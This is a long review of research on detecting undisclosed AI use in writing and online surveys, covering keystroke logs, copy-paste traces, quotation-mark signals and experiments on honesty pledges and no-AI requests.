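The classifier caught nearly all the simulated pasting and mislabeled only one of the 1,447 real sessions as pasted. A simpler rule, flagging any burst of more than 511 characters, caught 97% of the simulated sessions but also flagged 1.7% of the real ones. When the simulated writers pasted text in smaller chunks to avoid detection, the classifier still caught 82.5%.

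The two kinds of real session, nearly unaided and mixed, were much harder to tell apart. Davalos and Zhang use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cases a program catches with the share of its labels that are correct. The classifier scored 0.61 on nearly unaided sessions and 0.94 on mixed ones. Mixed sessions were so common that labeling every real session "mixed" would have scored 0.93 on them.

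The AI's contributions were small, which makes mixed work hard to spot. They averaged 68 characters, against 36 for the writers' own bursts, and they were bigger than the writer's 95th-percentile burst in only 19% of sessions. Yet writers kept 93% of the characters the AI supplied. Programmers, whom the researchers also studied, left only 14% of accepted code suggestions intact, perhaps because bad code, unlike bad prose, fails visibly.

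Davalos and Zhang consider the overlap desirable, since a log shouldn't make a student look guilty for using AI as the course permits. For a study that forbids AI, the overlap is a serious gap, because a participant who accepts ten suggestions has broken the rule, but the timing in their log looks like anyone else's.

The near-perfect result for pasting also needs caution, because the researchers scripted the behavior that the classifier then recognized. They acknowledge this and claim only that the features can pick up such behavior. The mixed condition doesn't cover a common way of working in 2026, in which a writer pastes a draft into a chatbot and pastes the reworded version back. The reworded text would arrive in one large burst, just as it would if the writer had no part in it. Timing can't separate the two cases, but a log that records the words can, because it will contain the writer's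 own draft.

### Retyping

A writer who knows that pasting shows up in the record can instead retype the AI's answer from another window. Careless retyping is often detectable. Davalos and Zhang cite a 2024 experiment that distinguished composed essays from transcribed ones with 99% accuracy. The Duolingo English Test uses a system that looks for copy-typing in keystroke and mouse data and alerts human proctors (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025, *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*).

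Someone who deliberately imitates the process of writing by retyping LLM text slowly, with pauses and false starts, would evade measures based only on timing, as Davalos and Zhang acknowledge. Most survey participants who turn to an LLM are presumably trying to avoid that much effort, but a graduate applicant has much more to gain from an hour of careful retyping.

### Screening survey answers

Survey researchers can do a much simpler check by comparing a participant's key presses with the submitted answer. In an invented example, someone who pressed 14 keys can't have typed a 60-word answer. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher and colleagues ran their keystroke tool in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025, with a total of 928 participants. The tool flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys, and the researchers then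 compared their key presses with their answers by hand. About 9% of participants submitted answers that failed this check, despite measures to deter them.

Failing the check is strong evidence that the text came from somewhere else, but it doesn't identify the source. Asher and colleagues describe the answers as consistent with "AI assistance or other forms of outsourced responding". The people who failed also did better on the tasks, by up to 1.5 standard deviations, answered questionnaires less consistently, and were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. These differences make innocent explanations less likely, because honest people who just like to draft in Word shouldn't show them.

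The tool misses mixed use, a limitation its makers report, according to Davalos and Zhang. For example, a participant who asks ChatGPT for three ideas and types them up in their own words presses as many keys as an unaided writer.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had 211 people take a survey in person to measure the false positive rate of a keystroke test (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026). The test flags implausibly fast or uniform typing, too few key presses, and suspicious pastes, with an allowance for autocomplete. It flagged none of the 211, so its true false positive rate for such people is probably below 1.5%. Online, it flagged 1.5% of respondents on Prolific and 37% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers designed the test to catch AI agents that fill in whole surveys, and they warn that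 it may miss people who use an LLM to improve their own answers.

### Traces left by copying

Copying from a chatbot sometimes leaves evidence in the finished text, which anyone can find without a log. Early versions of ChatGPT had a button labeled "Regenerate response", and authors who selected too much text copied the label into their manuscripts. *Academ-AI* (2024), a collection of apparent undisclosed AI use in academic publishing, contains 58 such cases, 11.6% of the total. In one, the phrase appeared in the reference list, and a check found that 18 of the 76 references did not seem to exist. Newer chatbots leave other traces. Since February 2025, text copied from ChatGPT has sometimes contained codes such as "turn0search0", according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*.

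Unless a text is about chatbots, leftover words such as "Ask ChatGPT" are almost conclusive evidence that someone pasted from one. They don't show how much the person pasted, and their absence means very little, because a writer can remove them in one careful reading. A paste log is harder to clean up. Xu and Malkin recorded a participant pasting those words along with an answer and deleting them before submitting.

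Quotation marks are a subtler trace, because word processors usually turn typed marks curly but can leave pasted straight ones as they are. Buschmann (2025), in *AIDetection*, argues that chatbots mostly produce straight marks, so an essay that mixes the two kinds may contain pasted passages. Buschmann's free tool counts both kinds and gives no verdict if every mark is straight, because the writer may have used a basic text editor. Buschmann also warns that text copied from Wikipedia can produce the same mixture, and that very short texts often contain no quotation marks or apostrophes.

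Buschmann tried the tool in an undergraduate writing class that allowed AI if students acknowledged it. Every flagged student who hadn't acknowledged using AI turned out to have used it. This is encouraging, but Buschmann gives no numbers and doesn't say how many AI users the tool missed.

The assumption about straight marks is also doubtful. Oxford's internal guidance on suspected AI use lists *curly* quotation marks as a sign, according to *'Curly quotation marks' and 'Americanisms'* (2026), a report in the student newspaper Cherwell based on a freedom of information request. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found eight different characters serving as apostrophes in the output of the LLMs it studied. Anyone relying on this signal would have to know which model the writer used and how its interface copies text.

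Databases and publishers can change characters too. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) found that em dashes survived in 96.4% of eligible biomedical abstracts from the Crossref database but in only 1.0% of those from PubMed. Someone counting dashes in PubMed would therefore conclude that almost nobody uses an LLM. Counts of whole words such as "notably" don't have this problem.

*Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses* (Buschmann, 2026) is a trial registered in January 2026 as a proper test of the quotation-mark signal. About 450 people would write an ending to a short story. A third would be allowed to use AI, a third would be told not to, and the rest would read nothing about AI. Afterwards, everyone would report whether they had used it, and Buschmann would compare their answers with the flags. The registry lists the trial as completed but contains no results,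 data or paper.

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. The registered rule flags answers with only straight marks as well as those with mixed marks, but browser text boxes often leave typed marks straight, so the rule could flag many people who typed every word. Self-reports are also a poor standard for checking the flags, because when a flag and a denial conflict, either could be wrong.

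### Privacy, consent and drafts written elsewhere

A keystroke log contains more than the submitted text. If someone answering a question about their health types a sentence and then deletes it, the log keeps it. The timing is sensitive too, because typing rhythms are stable enough to help identify a person. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) calls this a "privacy paradox", since writers have to give up private data to show that their work is authentic. It proposes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The writer could then prove that a session fits the pattern of human writing while keeping the log private. A forger who can imitate that pattern would still pass.

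A simpler protection is to log less. Davalos and Zhang point out that their features need only the amount of text that appears or disappears, not its content, and that for code a snapshot every 45 seconds was enough. But a log without the text would not preserve the earlier draft that could clear someone who had an LLM reword their own writing.

Participants should know about the logging before they start, as Xu and Malkin's did, but knowing can change how they work. Tran, Brown and Price (2026), in *I never knew what Provena did*, surveyed 73 students in a programming course that required a keystroke logger called Provena. Most accepted it, and 70% would have been happy to keep using it. Only 22% felt pressure from being recorded, but half worried that the tool would flag their normal habits as suspicious. One feared being flagged for getting the code right the first time, and another tried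 to be less messy. This complicates any study of how people write, because the mess is both what the study examines and the best evidence of honest work.

Tran and colleagues' numbers are probably somewhat too favorable, because fewer than half the students responded, the instructors never used the logs to accuse anyone, and Price designed the tool. The students also knew only vaguely what Provena recorded. A full explanation might reassure honest students, but dishonest ones would learn what to avoid.

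A log can look like copying even when the writer did nothing wrong, because many people draft in another program, dictate, paste a template or resume work they did offline. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier keystroke tool whose plagiarism check flagged nearly every file, because the assignments began with starter code that students had to paste. A survey can ask people to type their answers directly into its text box, but it would be unreasonable for a journal to ask three co-authors to work in a monitored editor for six months.

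Disabling paste removes the clearest signal of AI use. Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted something on one page of a pilot study. In the main study they blocked pasting and added other checks, and 4.7% still tried to copy or paste. These attempts are worth logging, but the log no longer shows what a participant would have submitted, and anyone determined to use an LLM can retype its answer.

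### Recording oneself as proof

The same record can protect a writer. A wrongly flagged author can usually offer only a denial, but a version history shows paragraphs being added, moved and deleted over weeks, which is tedious to fake afterwards. Some of the students in Tran and colleagues' survey valued Provena for this reason, and one said it would let them prove their innocence if accused. *Humanly* (2026) presents a writing platform built for this purpose. The platform logs the writer's activity and issues certificates that a reader can check against claims about AI use.

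The objection to asking writers for a record of their process is that it makes honest people responsible for dispelling a suspicion they did nothing to cause. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* describes Leigh Burrell, a student in Houston who received a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her grade because her professor believed a chatbot had written it. Other students now record their screens for hours while doing homework. Even these recordings aren't complete proof, since they don't show whether the student is also using a phone.

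Davalos and Zhang would use logs only under conditions that ease this burden. Writers should know in advance what the system records and see the same timeline as the person judging them. If the system flags a writer, that person should talk with the writer rather than treat the flag as a decision. Davalos and Zhang also want institutions to measure false positives separately for different groups before using logs, because people writing in a second language pause differently.

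These conditions help only writers who have a record. If many writers volunteer their version histories, an editor may become suspicious of those who don't. Automatic version history takes no extra effort, so accepting it as a defense is easy to justify. But treating its absence as evidence of AI use would penalize people who write on paper, dictate or work offline, whether or not they have used an LLM.

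## Do honesty pledges make people more honest?

Many writers leave no record of how they worked, so institutions often ask them for a promise instead. Psychologists and economists have tested pledges, oaths and no-cheating declarations on cheating unrelated to AI. Their experiments suggest that a well-worded pledge makes some people more honest, but a substantial minority still cheat after agreeing to one.

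### The signature at the top of the form

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported, in a paper that became famous, that people who signed an honesty statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, cheated less than people who signed at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, 101 students solved puzzles and then reported their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax form, which determined their pay. In a field study of 13,488 customers of a car insurer, those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Low mileage usually makes insurance cheaper, so the higher figures looked like a sign of honesty. Moving a signature line costs almost nothing, and governments around the world tried to use the idea.

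Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran five experiments and found no benefit from signing first. The team, which by then included all five original authors, also repeated the 2012 laboratory experiment with 1,235 people and again found that where people signed made no difference. They also reported that the two groups of customers in the insurance study had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, a gap that random assignment would almost never produce in a sample that large.

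*Clusterfake*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, recounts how the blog's writers examined the insurance data in 2021 and concluded that someone had fabricated them. The journal retracted the paper that year.

This episode discredits a claim about where to sign an honesty statement. Kristal and colleagues stress that they lacked the evidence to say whether signing one is better than signing nothing, which is the question that matters for a no-AI pledge.

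### Twenty-one oaths in a tax game

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of whether honesty pledges make people more honest. A group of 44 researchers proposed and selected 21 short oaths, which the study tested on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting items quickly, then reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax on the reported amount, which they were told would go to the Red Cross. They could underreport without being punished.

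Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* reports that 31.3% of people who took no oath were dishonest, compared with 18.5% of those who took the most effective one. Tax compliance, the average share of their income that people declared, was 86.2% across all the oaths and 82.3% without one. Ten of the 21 oaths raised it by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no statistically significant effect.

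The baseline oath was "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study." The others changed it or added to it:

| What the oath added | Example | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The exact behavior | "honest information when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | Largest, 8.5 points |
| The rule | "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study" | Second largest |
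| Honesty as all or nothing | "either the reporting is honest or it is not" | Modest |
| A social norm | "most people agree that reporting honestly is the right thing to do" | Modest |
| Self-image | "I am an honest person" | Not significant |
| Social bonds | "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | Not significant |

It's hard to guess which wordings will work. Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary* of the study reports that neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, though the experts did somewhat better. A university that drafts a pledge about character and trust because it sounds inspiring may well have picked a kind that doesn't work.

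Out of 100 people in this game, about 69 would have been honest without an oath. The best oath made about 13 more honest, and the other 18 or so cheated anyway. The figure of 13 is probably a little high, because the best of 21 results is usually partly due to luck.

Oaths also worked better when people took them after the sorting task, immediately before reporting their income, than at the start of the experiment. Retyping the oath instead of ticking a box made no difference on average, although it seemed to strengthen some of the oaths that already worked.

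Smaller studies by the same group also found less dishonesty after an oath. In Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2023), *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, oaths lowered the odds of dishonesty by 21% (an odds ratio of 0.79) across seven preregistered experiments with 7,566 people. That would lower a cheating rate of 30% to about 25%. The researchers also cite an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that found a small benefit, but with signs that studies finding a benefit were more likely to be published.

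### Experiments that found no benefit

Universities commonly use honor codes, which are rules that members promise to follow, often by signing a statement. *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that all of the top ten American universities in a 2019 ranking had an honor code or similar code of conduct, and that four required undergraduates to sign or pledge it.

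The same researchers tested two typical declarations in Germany. Participants signed one of them, or nothing, at the start of a session. They then spent 15 minutes on a survey about inheritance tax and saw a computer draw a number from one to six. They earned €5 if they reported a five. Among people who had drawn another number, 32.5% of those who signed nothing claimed a five, compared with 31.1% of those who signed a declaration to "acknowledge the principles of ethically sound behavior" and 31.3% of those who promised not to violate the rules and were warned about exclusion from future experiments.

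These results conflict less with the tax game than they seem to. Neither declaration mentioned reporting the number, and participants signed well before they could cheat. The groups were also fairly small, about 230 people each. Pooling the two declarations gives a 95% interval from about 9 percentage points fewer cheaters to 6 more, so a useful effect is still possible.

Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams*, tested an honesty declaration in real exams. They detected copying by checking whether students who sat next to each other gave more similar multiple-choice answers than students who sat apart. Under normal supervision, at least 7.7% of neighboring pairs had copied. Close monitoring eliminated the copying, but signing the declaration doubled it. Students had specifically promised on the exam's cover sheet not to use unauthorized materials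 and not to give or receive help, according to the experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

The researchers think the declaration weakened the norm against cheating. Students who had assumed that nobody copies may start to doubt it when the university asks them to sign a declaration. In an early version of the paper, Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky (2019) attribute the increase in cheating to students of below-average ability, who presumably had the most to gain from copying their neighbors.

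Alm, Button and colleagues (2026), in *Do academic honesty statements work?*, randomly assigned whether students received an honesty statement before an exam and found no significant difference in their scores. This is weaker evidence, because scores are an indirect measure of cheating. If 10% of a class cheats and each cheater gains 10 points, a statement that stopped half of them would lower the class average by only half a point, which an experiment could easily miss. Alm and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

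### Larger prizes and real forms

Ekström, Bjorvatn and colleagues (2025), in *Making a promise increases the moral cost of lying*, tested the effect of a promise on 7,200 people from the general populations of Norway and the United States. Participants privately guessed a dice roll and got a chance at a $100 bonus if they reported guessing correctly. Nobody recorded the guesses, so the researchers couldn't tell which individuals lied, but they could estimate how many did from how far the number of reported successes exceeded chance.

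About 28% of people lied when they made no promise. An explicit promise to report accurately reduced this by 7 percentage points on average, and the effect was equally strong in both countries. It disappeared when the form had already selected "Yes" for the participant, and adding "We trust you" didn't help (Urban, 2025, *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest*).

Results on real forms are more mixed. *Honesty pledges* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2023) describes several government trials. Companies that sell to the US government owe fees on those sales, and the median amount they reported was $445 higher after officials added an honesty pledge to the top of the online form. The British tax authority credits a pledge on a digital tax return with £200 million in extra revenue over 12 months. A similar pledge in Guatemala had no effect, possibly because it appeared in a pop-up box that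 people hurried through. The British pledge also mentioned fines and prosecution, so those warnings, rather than the promise itself, may have raised the revenue.

The most relevant trial for universities involved people competing for a place. Hristova, Schmidtke and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral intervention to increase honest responses using pledges*, randomly gave an honesty pledge to some of 12,388 applicants to volunteer at the 2022 football World Cup in Qatar. Among applicants who didn't speak Arabic, those who took the pledge were less likely to overstate their Arabic. But the pledge group reported better English than the others. Hristova and colleagues suspect that applicants felt more pressure to present themselves well where a skill was mandatory, and that the pledge may have prompted them to justify a flattering answer. Some applicants in the pledge group may also have rated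 their English more accurately, since applicants rated themselves.

### Why a pledge might work

One theory is that a promise makes lying feel more wrong, because the liar also breaks their word. It predicts that pledges work even when nobody can find out, but only when people feel they chose to make the promise. Both predictions held in the Norwegian and American experiments.

Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, studied this in more detail with a game between an adviser and an investor. The adviser sees three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and tells the investor how many stars there are. Advisers earn much more if the investor puts money in, so they are tempted to exaggerate. The program then reveals one card at random. A blank card exposes the lie if the adviser announced three stars, but if the adviser announced two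 when there was only one, the blank could just be bad luck.

All the advisers had instructions to report the true number, but only 9.2% always did so over 18 rounds. When they had to type out an oath that the investors didn't know about, 39.7% always told the truth, and when the investors did know, 74% did. Making the advisers' decisions untraceable to the experimenters changed nothing. Oath-takers who lied also told fewer lies that a card could expose, but about as many deniable ones. The researchers summarize the cost of breaking an oath as

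$$\text{cost} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{detectable}]$$

Here α is the cost of any lie that breaks the oath, and β is an extra cost that applies only if the lie could be exposed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 6, β is 8, and a lie would earn the adviser 10. The adviser will tell a deniable lie, which costs 6, but not one that could be exposed, which costs 14. Because anonymity made no difference, Kingsuwankul and colleagues think people avoid lies that could be exposed mainly to spare themselves clear proof of their own dishonesty.

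The effects in this game are much larger than in the other experiments. It had only about 75 advisers per group, mostly students who took the oath in a laboratory, and advisers counted as honest only if they never lied in 18 rounds. The ranking of the conditions is probably more reliable than the effect sizes.

If pledges work by making rules clearer, specific wording should beat appeals to character, as it did in the tax game. A summary by the business school IESE connects this to research showing that people are more likely to achieve clearer goals. A pledge should then add little where everybody already knows the rule, which might explain why declarations failed to help in exams, though not why one of them made copying worse.

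A pledge might also work by reminding people that they could be caught and punished. If so, mentioning a penalty should help, but the German declaration that threatened exclusion did no better than the one about ethics. In *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, telling students that their teachers could detect plagiarism had little effect, but telling students that they had been caught and were on a watch list reduced their later cheating attempts by at least 65%.

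Peer and colleagues argue that a pledge's effect depends on involvement, the effort and attention a person puts into making it. In four preregistered studies with over 5,000 people, they paid participants for each number puzzle they said they had solved. Mazar and Ariely, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the retracted 2012 paper, but the data from the four studies are public.

In the fourth study, participants solved 15 puzzles, watched a five-minute video and then solved 15 more. Before the first set, some ticked a box to agree to a pledge and others had to retype it in full. Half of each group did the same again before the second set. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people claimed to have solved:

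| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 40.2% | 41.3% |
| Ticked a box once | 33.4% | 36.2% |
| Ticked a box before each set | 33.4% | 31.3% |
| Retyped the pledge once | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Retyped it before each set | 28.2% | 28.8% |

The figures for the first set combine people who pledged once with people who pledged twice. People who ticked the box once gradually claimed more as the puzzles went on, and by the end they claimed almost as much as people who had made no pledge. Retyping the pledge had a more lasting effect, and repeating it mostly helped people who had only ticked a box.

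According to involvement theory, retyping a pledge works because people take in what they are promising. People who retyped the pledge remembered it much better, but this didn't statistically explain their more honest reports. Retyping may instead work by making the promise feel more deliberate, which would make this theory similar to the one about moral costs. In the larger tax game, retyping showed no average benefit, so its advantage may also depend on the wording or the task.

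### From cheating games to AI use

Most of these experiments measured whether people misreport something for money, whereas a person who breaks a no-AI pledge mainly saves effort. The closest parallel is *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (Jacquemet, James and colleagues, 2021), which asked workers on Mechanical Turk to flip a coin ten times and paid them 10 cents for each head they reported. Half the workers were first asked to swear upon their honor to answer truthfully. Ten heads out of ten almost never happens by chance, but 17.8% of workers claimed it without the oath and 12.9% with it.

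Many workers, however, never flipped the coin. Without the oath, about 42% answered in under 30 seconds, too quickly to have made ten flips. The share was 40% with the oath, a difference that could be due to chance. Having ChatGPT write a survey answer is more like skipping the flips than inflating the count, so this result is discouraging for no-AI pledges. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the workers swore only to answer truthfully, which didn't commit them to doing the task properly. A no-AI pledge covers the work itself, so it might do better.

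The results on wording carry over more easily. SMU's statement resembles the successful oaths because it names the behavior. A general promise that an essay is the applicant's own work is closer to the baseline oath, and someone who had an LLM reword a draft could still decide that the essay qualifies. Even a "no AI" pledge doesn't make using a grammar checker feel more dishonest to people who sincerely think it doesn't count as AI.

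AI use is also usually easy to deny, especially when it is mixed with the writer's own work. If pledge-breakers behave like the advisers in the card game, they won't paste in a whole essay but may still take a few suggestions or have AI reword a paragraph. Detectors and typing records are worst at catching this kind of use.

Some writers may also see AI use as harmless. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath reduced the proportion of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, but it worked much better on lies that hurt the other player than on lies that benefited both. A reviewer who believes that an LLM makes a review clearer for everyone may feel little guilt about breaking a promise not to use one.

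A no-AI pledge may also have to last longer than the promises in these studies. In the tax game, the oath worked best immediately before people had a chance to lie, but the temptation to use AI lasts as long as the writing does, which may be weeks for a paper or an application essay. Peer and colleagues saw the effect of a ticked box fade within a single session. The longest test here is *Promises on the go*, in which people agreed to put a stamp on a postcard and mail it back within a week. It reports that 54% of those who promised did so, and 52% of those who agreed without using the word "promise". Some of the others probably just forgot, which is less likely to explain why someone would break a no-AI pledge. But the result shows that many sincere commitments to a tiny task fail within days.

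Peer and colleagues warn that their results, which come from studies with bonuses of a few pounds, may not apply where people have much more to gain. This matters more for graduate admissions than for a paid survey, where an hour of honest writing is worth a few dollars and the participant will never meet the researcher.

Almost everyone agrees to a pledge when asked, so a signature reveals very little about the signer. When Jacquemet and colleagues asked roughly 680 workers to swear an oath before the coin task, only two declined. After the task, the researchers unexpectedly asked the other group to swear that their reported number was true, promising to pay them either way. Workers who had claimed many heads or answered too quickly were less likely to agree. Refusing this later oath is therefore some evidence of cheating, although people can also refuse because they dislike oaths or aren't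 sure they counted correctly.

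## Do study participants avoid AI when they are asked to?

Some participants avoid AI when asked, but a request alone seems to deter few people, and no published experiment is large enough to measure what a no-AI pledge adds. The two most informative experiments recruited paid participants online. In the larger one, from 2023, a direct request barely lowered estimated AI use among people who could still copy and paste, but it made them much less likely to admit using it. In the other, from 2025, none of the 50 people who saw a pledge showed signs of AI use, compared with only four of the 50 who did not see one.

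### The 2023 experiment with medical abstracts

Veselovsky and colleagues first measured how many people used an LLM when nobody mentioned AI. On July 3, 2023, they had 168 Prolific workers each summarize a medical abstract in at least 100 words. They trained a classifier on human summaries from the 2019 study and new ones by ChatGPT and GPT-4. From its scores, they estimated that 33% to 35% of the workers' summaries were AI-written, depending on how they converted the scores into a prevalence. The keystroke log supports this estimate. The classifier had no access to the log, but it labeled 55% of the summaries as AI when the worker had copied text and only 9% of the rest.

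Three weeks later, the researchers randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined three wordings of the instructions with three levels of difficulty in using an LLM. Workers who got no request to avoid AI read only that the researchers expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some by hand. The indirect request asked for "the best human generated responses possible" in the worker's own words. The direct request told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would be monitoring for it. The researchers either added no obstacle to using an LLM, showed the abstract as an image so that nobody could copy its text, or disabled copy and paste altogether.

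The table shows the classifier's estimate of LLM use in each group, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | No request | Indirect request | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 27.6% (21.0–34.6) | 28.5% (21.7–35.8) | 24.0% (18.6–29.6) |
| Abstract as an image | 21.5% (16.0–27.4) | 19.8% (14.2–25.8) | 15.9% (11.9–20.3) |
| Copy and paste disabled | 24.1% (18.3–30.4) | 19.3% (14.6–24.5) | 15.8% (11.8–20.4) |

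With no obstacle, the direct request lowered the estimate by 3.6 points. Given the intervals, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 5, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the request worked. Averaged over all three rows, the direct request lowered estimated use by about 6 points, from 24% to 19%, which the researchers found statistically significant. Each obstacle lowered it by 7 or 8 points. The indirect request lowered it by only 2, which could easily be chance.

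The direct request therefore seems to have deterred about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have used an LLM. The indirect request had little effect, which fits the tax game results, where oaths that named the behavior worked best. A worker can paste in an LLM's summary, change a few words and feel that they have written it "in your own words".

The experiment can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of the warning about monitoring, because workers received either both or neither. Workers who already knew that researchers study AI use on such platforms were no less likely to use AI. This is weak evidence that the warning mattered little, since knowing about such research is different from being told that someone is checking this task. The experiment also tested a request rather than a pledge, because the workers read an instruction but didn't promise to follow it.

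### Fewer admissions, similar use

After the task, the researchers asked participants whether they had used AI tools and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay or account. They also looked for two signs that someone had almost certainly used ChatGPT. One was a set of four blank lines that ChatGPT's website added when a user copied an answer in a certain way. The other was finishing faster than someone who reads 400 words a minute and types 80, which means under two and a quarter minutes for a 400-word abstract and a 100-word summary. These strict criteria miss most LLM users but produce few false positives.

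The three measures give different pictures of the direct request, even among people who faced no obstacle:

| | No request | Direct request |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's estimate | 27.6% (21.0–34.6) | 24.0% (18.6–29.6) |
| Strict signs | 10.9% (4.9–18.3) | 7.1% (3.0–12.1) |
| Admitted use | 15.8% (8.5–24.4) | 3.0% (0.0–7.1) |

Going by the percentages, 13 of the 82 people who had read no request admitted using AI, compared with 3 of the 99 who had read the direct one. Seven of those 99 showed the strict signs, so at least four people who had almost certainly used ChatGPT denied it. Across all nine groups, 31 people showed the signs, and 11 of them admitted using AI.

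If the classifier's estimates are right, and everyone who admitted using AI had really done so, about 23 people who weren't asked to avoid LLMs used one, and more than half of them admitted it. About 24 people used one despite being asked not to, and only one in eight of them admitted it. This suggests that the request changed what people would admit more than what they did. LLM users who had read no rule lost nothing by admitting it, but those who had read the direct request would be admitting to breaking a rule, possibly to someone who had been watching.

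The evidence for this is only suggestive. The fall in admissions is probably real, with an interval of about 4 to 21 points. But it is about 9 points larger than the estimated fall in use, and with groups this small, that gap could be chance. The pattern also didn't hold when the researchers disabled copy and paste. In that case, 9.1% admitted using AI after the direct request, compared with 4.9% after no request. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that stricter measures may make users more reluctant to admit what they did. A low rate of admissions after a ban therefore doesn't prove that the ban worked.

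According to the version of the study published in 2025, the direct request also led people to keep 5.8% fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries. The result was similar among summaries classified as human. The researchers suspect that workers became wary of reusing phrases from the abstract, which is a legitimate way to summarize. This is a problem for a study of how people lose information when they summarize, because the instruction changes the behavior the researchers want to measure.

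### How others quote the 2023 figures

The experiment is more than three years old, and its obstacles to using AI are the most outdated part. Chatbots can now read images, so anyone can send one a screenshot of the abstract. Researchers and platforms still cite the results as if they applied to any study.

*Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), a privacy study with 44 participants, blocked pasting and asked people to commit to not using chatbots, on the grounds that such methods have cut suspected use by 50%. Suspected use actually fell by 43%, from 27.6% to 15.8%, after a direct request with a warning about monitoring, on a task chosen because LLMs do it easily. Nobody has tested whether a commitment plus blocked pasting has the same effect on reflections about privacy.

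Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* tells researchers that explicit, reasoned instructions measurably reduce AI use, from 10.9% to 7.1%. Those figures count participants who showed the strict signs of AI use, 9 of the 82 who weren't asked to avoid AI and 7 of the 99 who were. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the tested request gave no reason for the rule. Prolific's advice to state the rule explicitly and explain it is sensible, but this experiment doesn't measure how much that helps.

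### A pledge in a short survey

Xu and Malkin tested something closer to a real pledge in July and August 2025. They paid 250 Americans to complete a survey about drones and privacy, with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. One group on Prolific first saw a page where the researchers explained that they needed "real opinions of real people" and asked participants not to use any AI tools. The page listed ChatGPT and Grammarly as examples, so it was clear that grammar checkers counted. Participants then had to either agree to complete the survey without AI or state that they couldn't guarantee it.

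To find suspected LLM users, Xu and Malkin looked at copying and pasting. A single copy or paste was weak evidence, since 31% of participants had at least one. They flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, those who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, and those who admitted using an LLM. When pasting was impossible, they had to judge each answer and its log by hand.

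| Version of the survey | Platform | People | Suspected of using an LLM | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 4 (8%) | 0 |
| 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| 5 minutes, with the pledge | Prolific | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 41 (83.7%) | 19 (38.8%) |
| 5 minutes, pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 14 (27.5%) | 16 (31.4%) |

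Luck, rather than the pledge, could easily explain the fall from four suspected users to none. If the pledge did nothing, and four of the 100 people in the two groups would have used an LLM either way, each of the four would be equally likely to be in either group. The chance that all four were in the group without the pledge would then be about ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 6%. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to 12%, well above the 5% cutoff that researchers usually use. Xu and Malkin also corrected for the number of comparisons in their study, which raised the figure to 97%.

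The result is just as consistent with a pledge that works very well. Zero out of 50 fits a true rate of AI use between 0% and about 6%, and four out of 50 fits a rate between 2% and 19%. These ranges overlap, so the pledge may have eliminated AI use or done nothing. The 10-minute survey had only one suspected user even without a pledge, which shows how much such small numbers vary. Researchers would need about 550 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop in AI use from 8% to 4%.

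Although the method identified no suspected AI users, some of the 50 participants may still have broken the pledge. Someone who wrote an answer and had Grammarly's browser extension reword it would have broken it without copying or pasting anything. The method would also miss people who retyped a chatbot's answer, or who sent it screenshots and pasted only one or two replies. The result shows that nobody pasted AI answers throughout the survey, which is the most damaging kind of AI use but only one of several the pledge ruled out.

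None of the 150 Prolific participants admitted using an LLM, although they were told that their answer wouldn't affect their pay. At most five were suspected of using one, so few admissions would be expected. Those five may have lied, or they may have drafted their answers in another program and pasted them in, and Xu and Malkin had no independent way to check.

### What the Mechanical Turk figure means

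The 83.7% rate on Mechanical Turk is so high that it probably reflects something other than ordinary people taking a shortcut. Of the 49 participants there, 20 had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, while nobody on Prolific did. A few people may have been running several accounts each.

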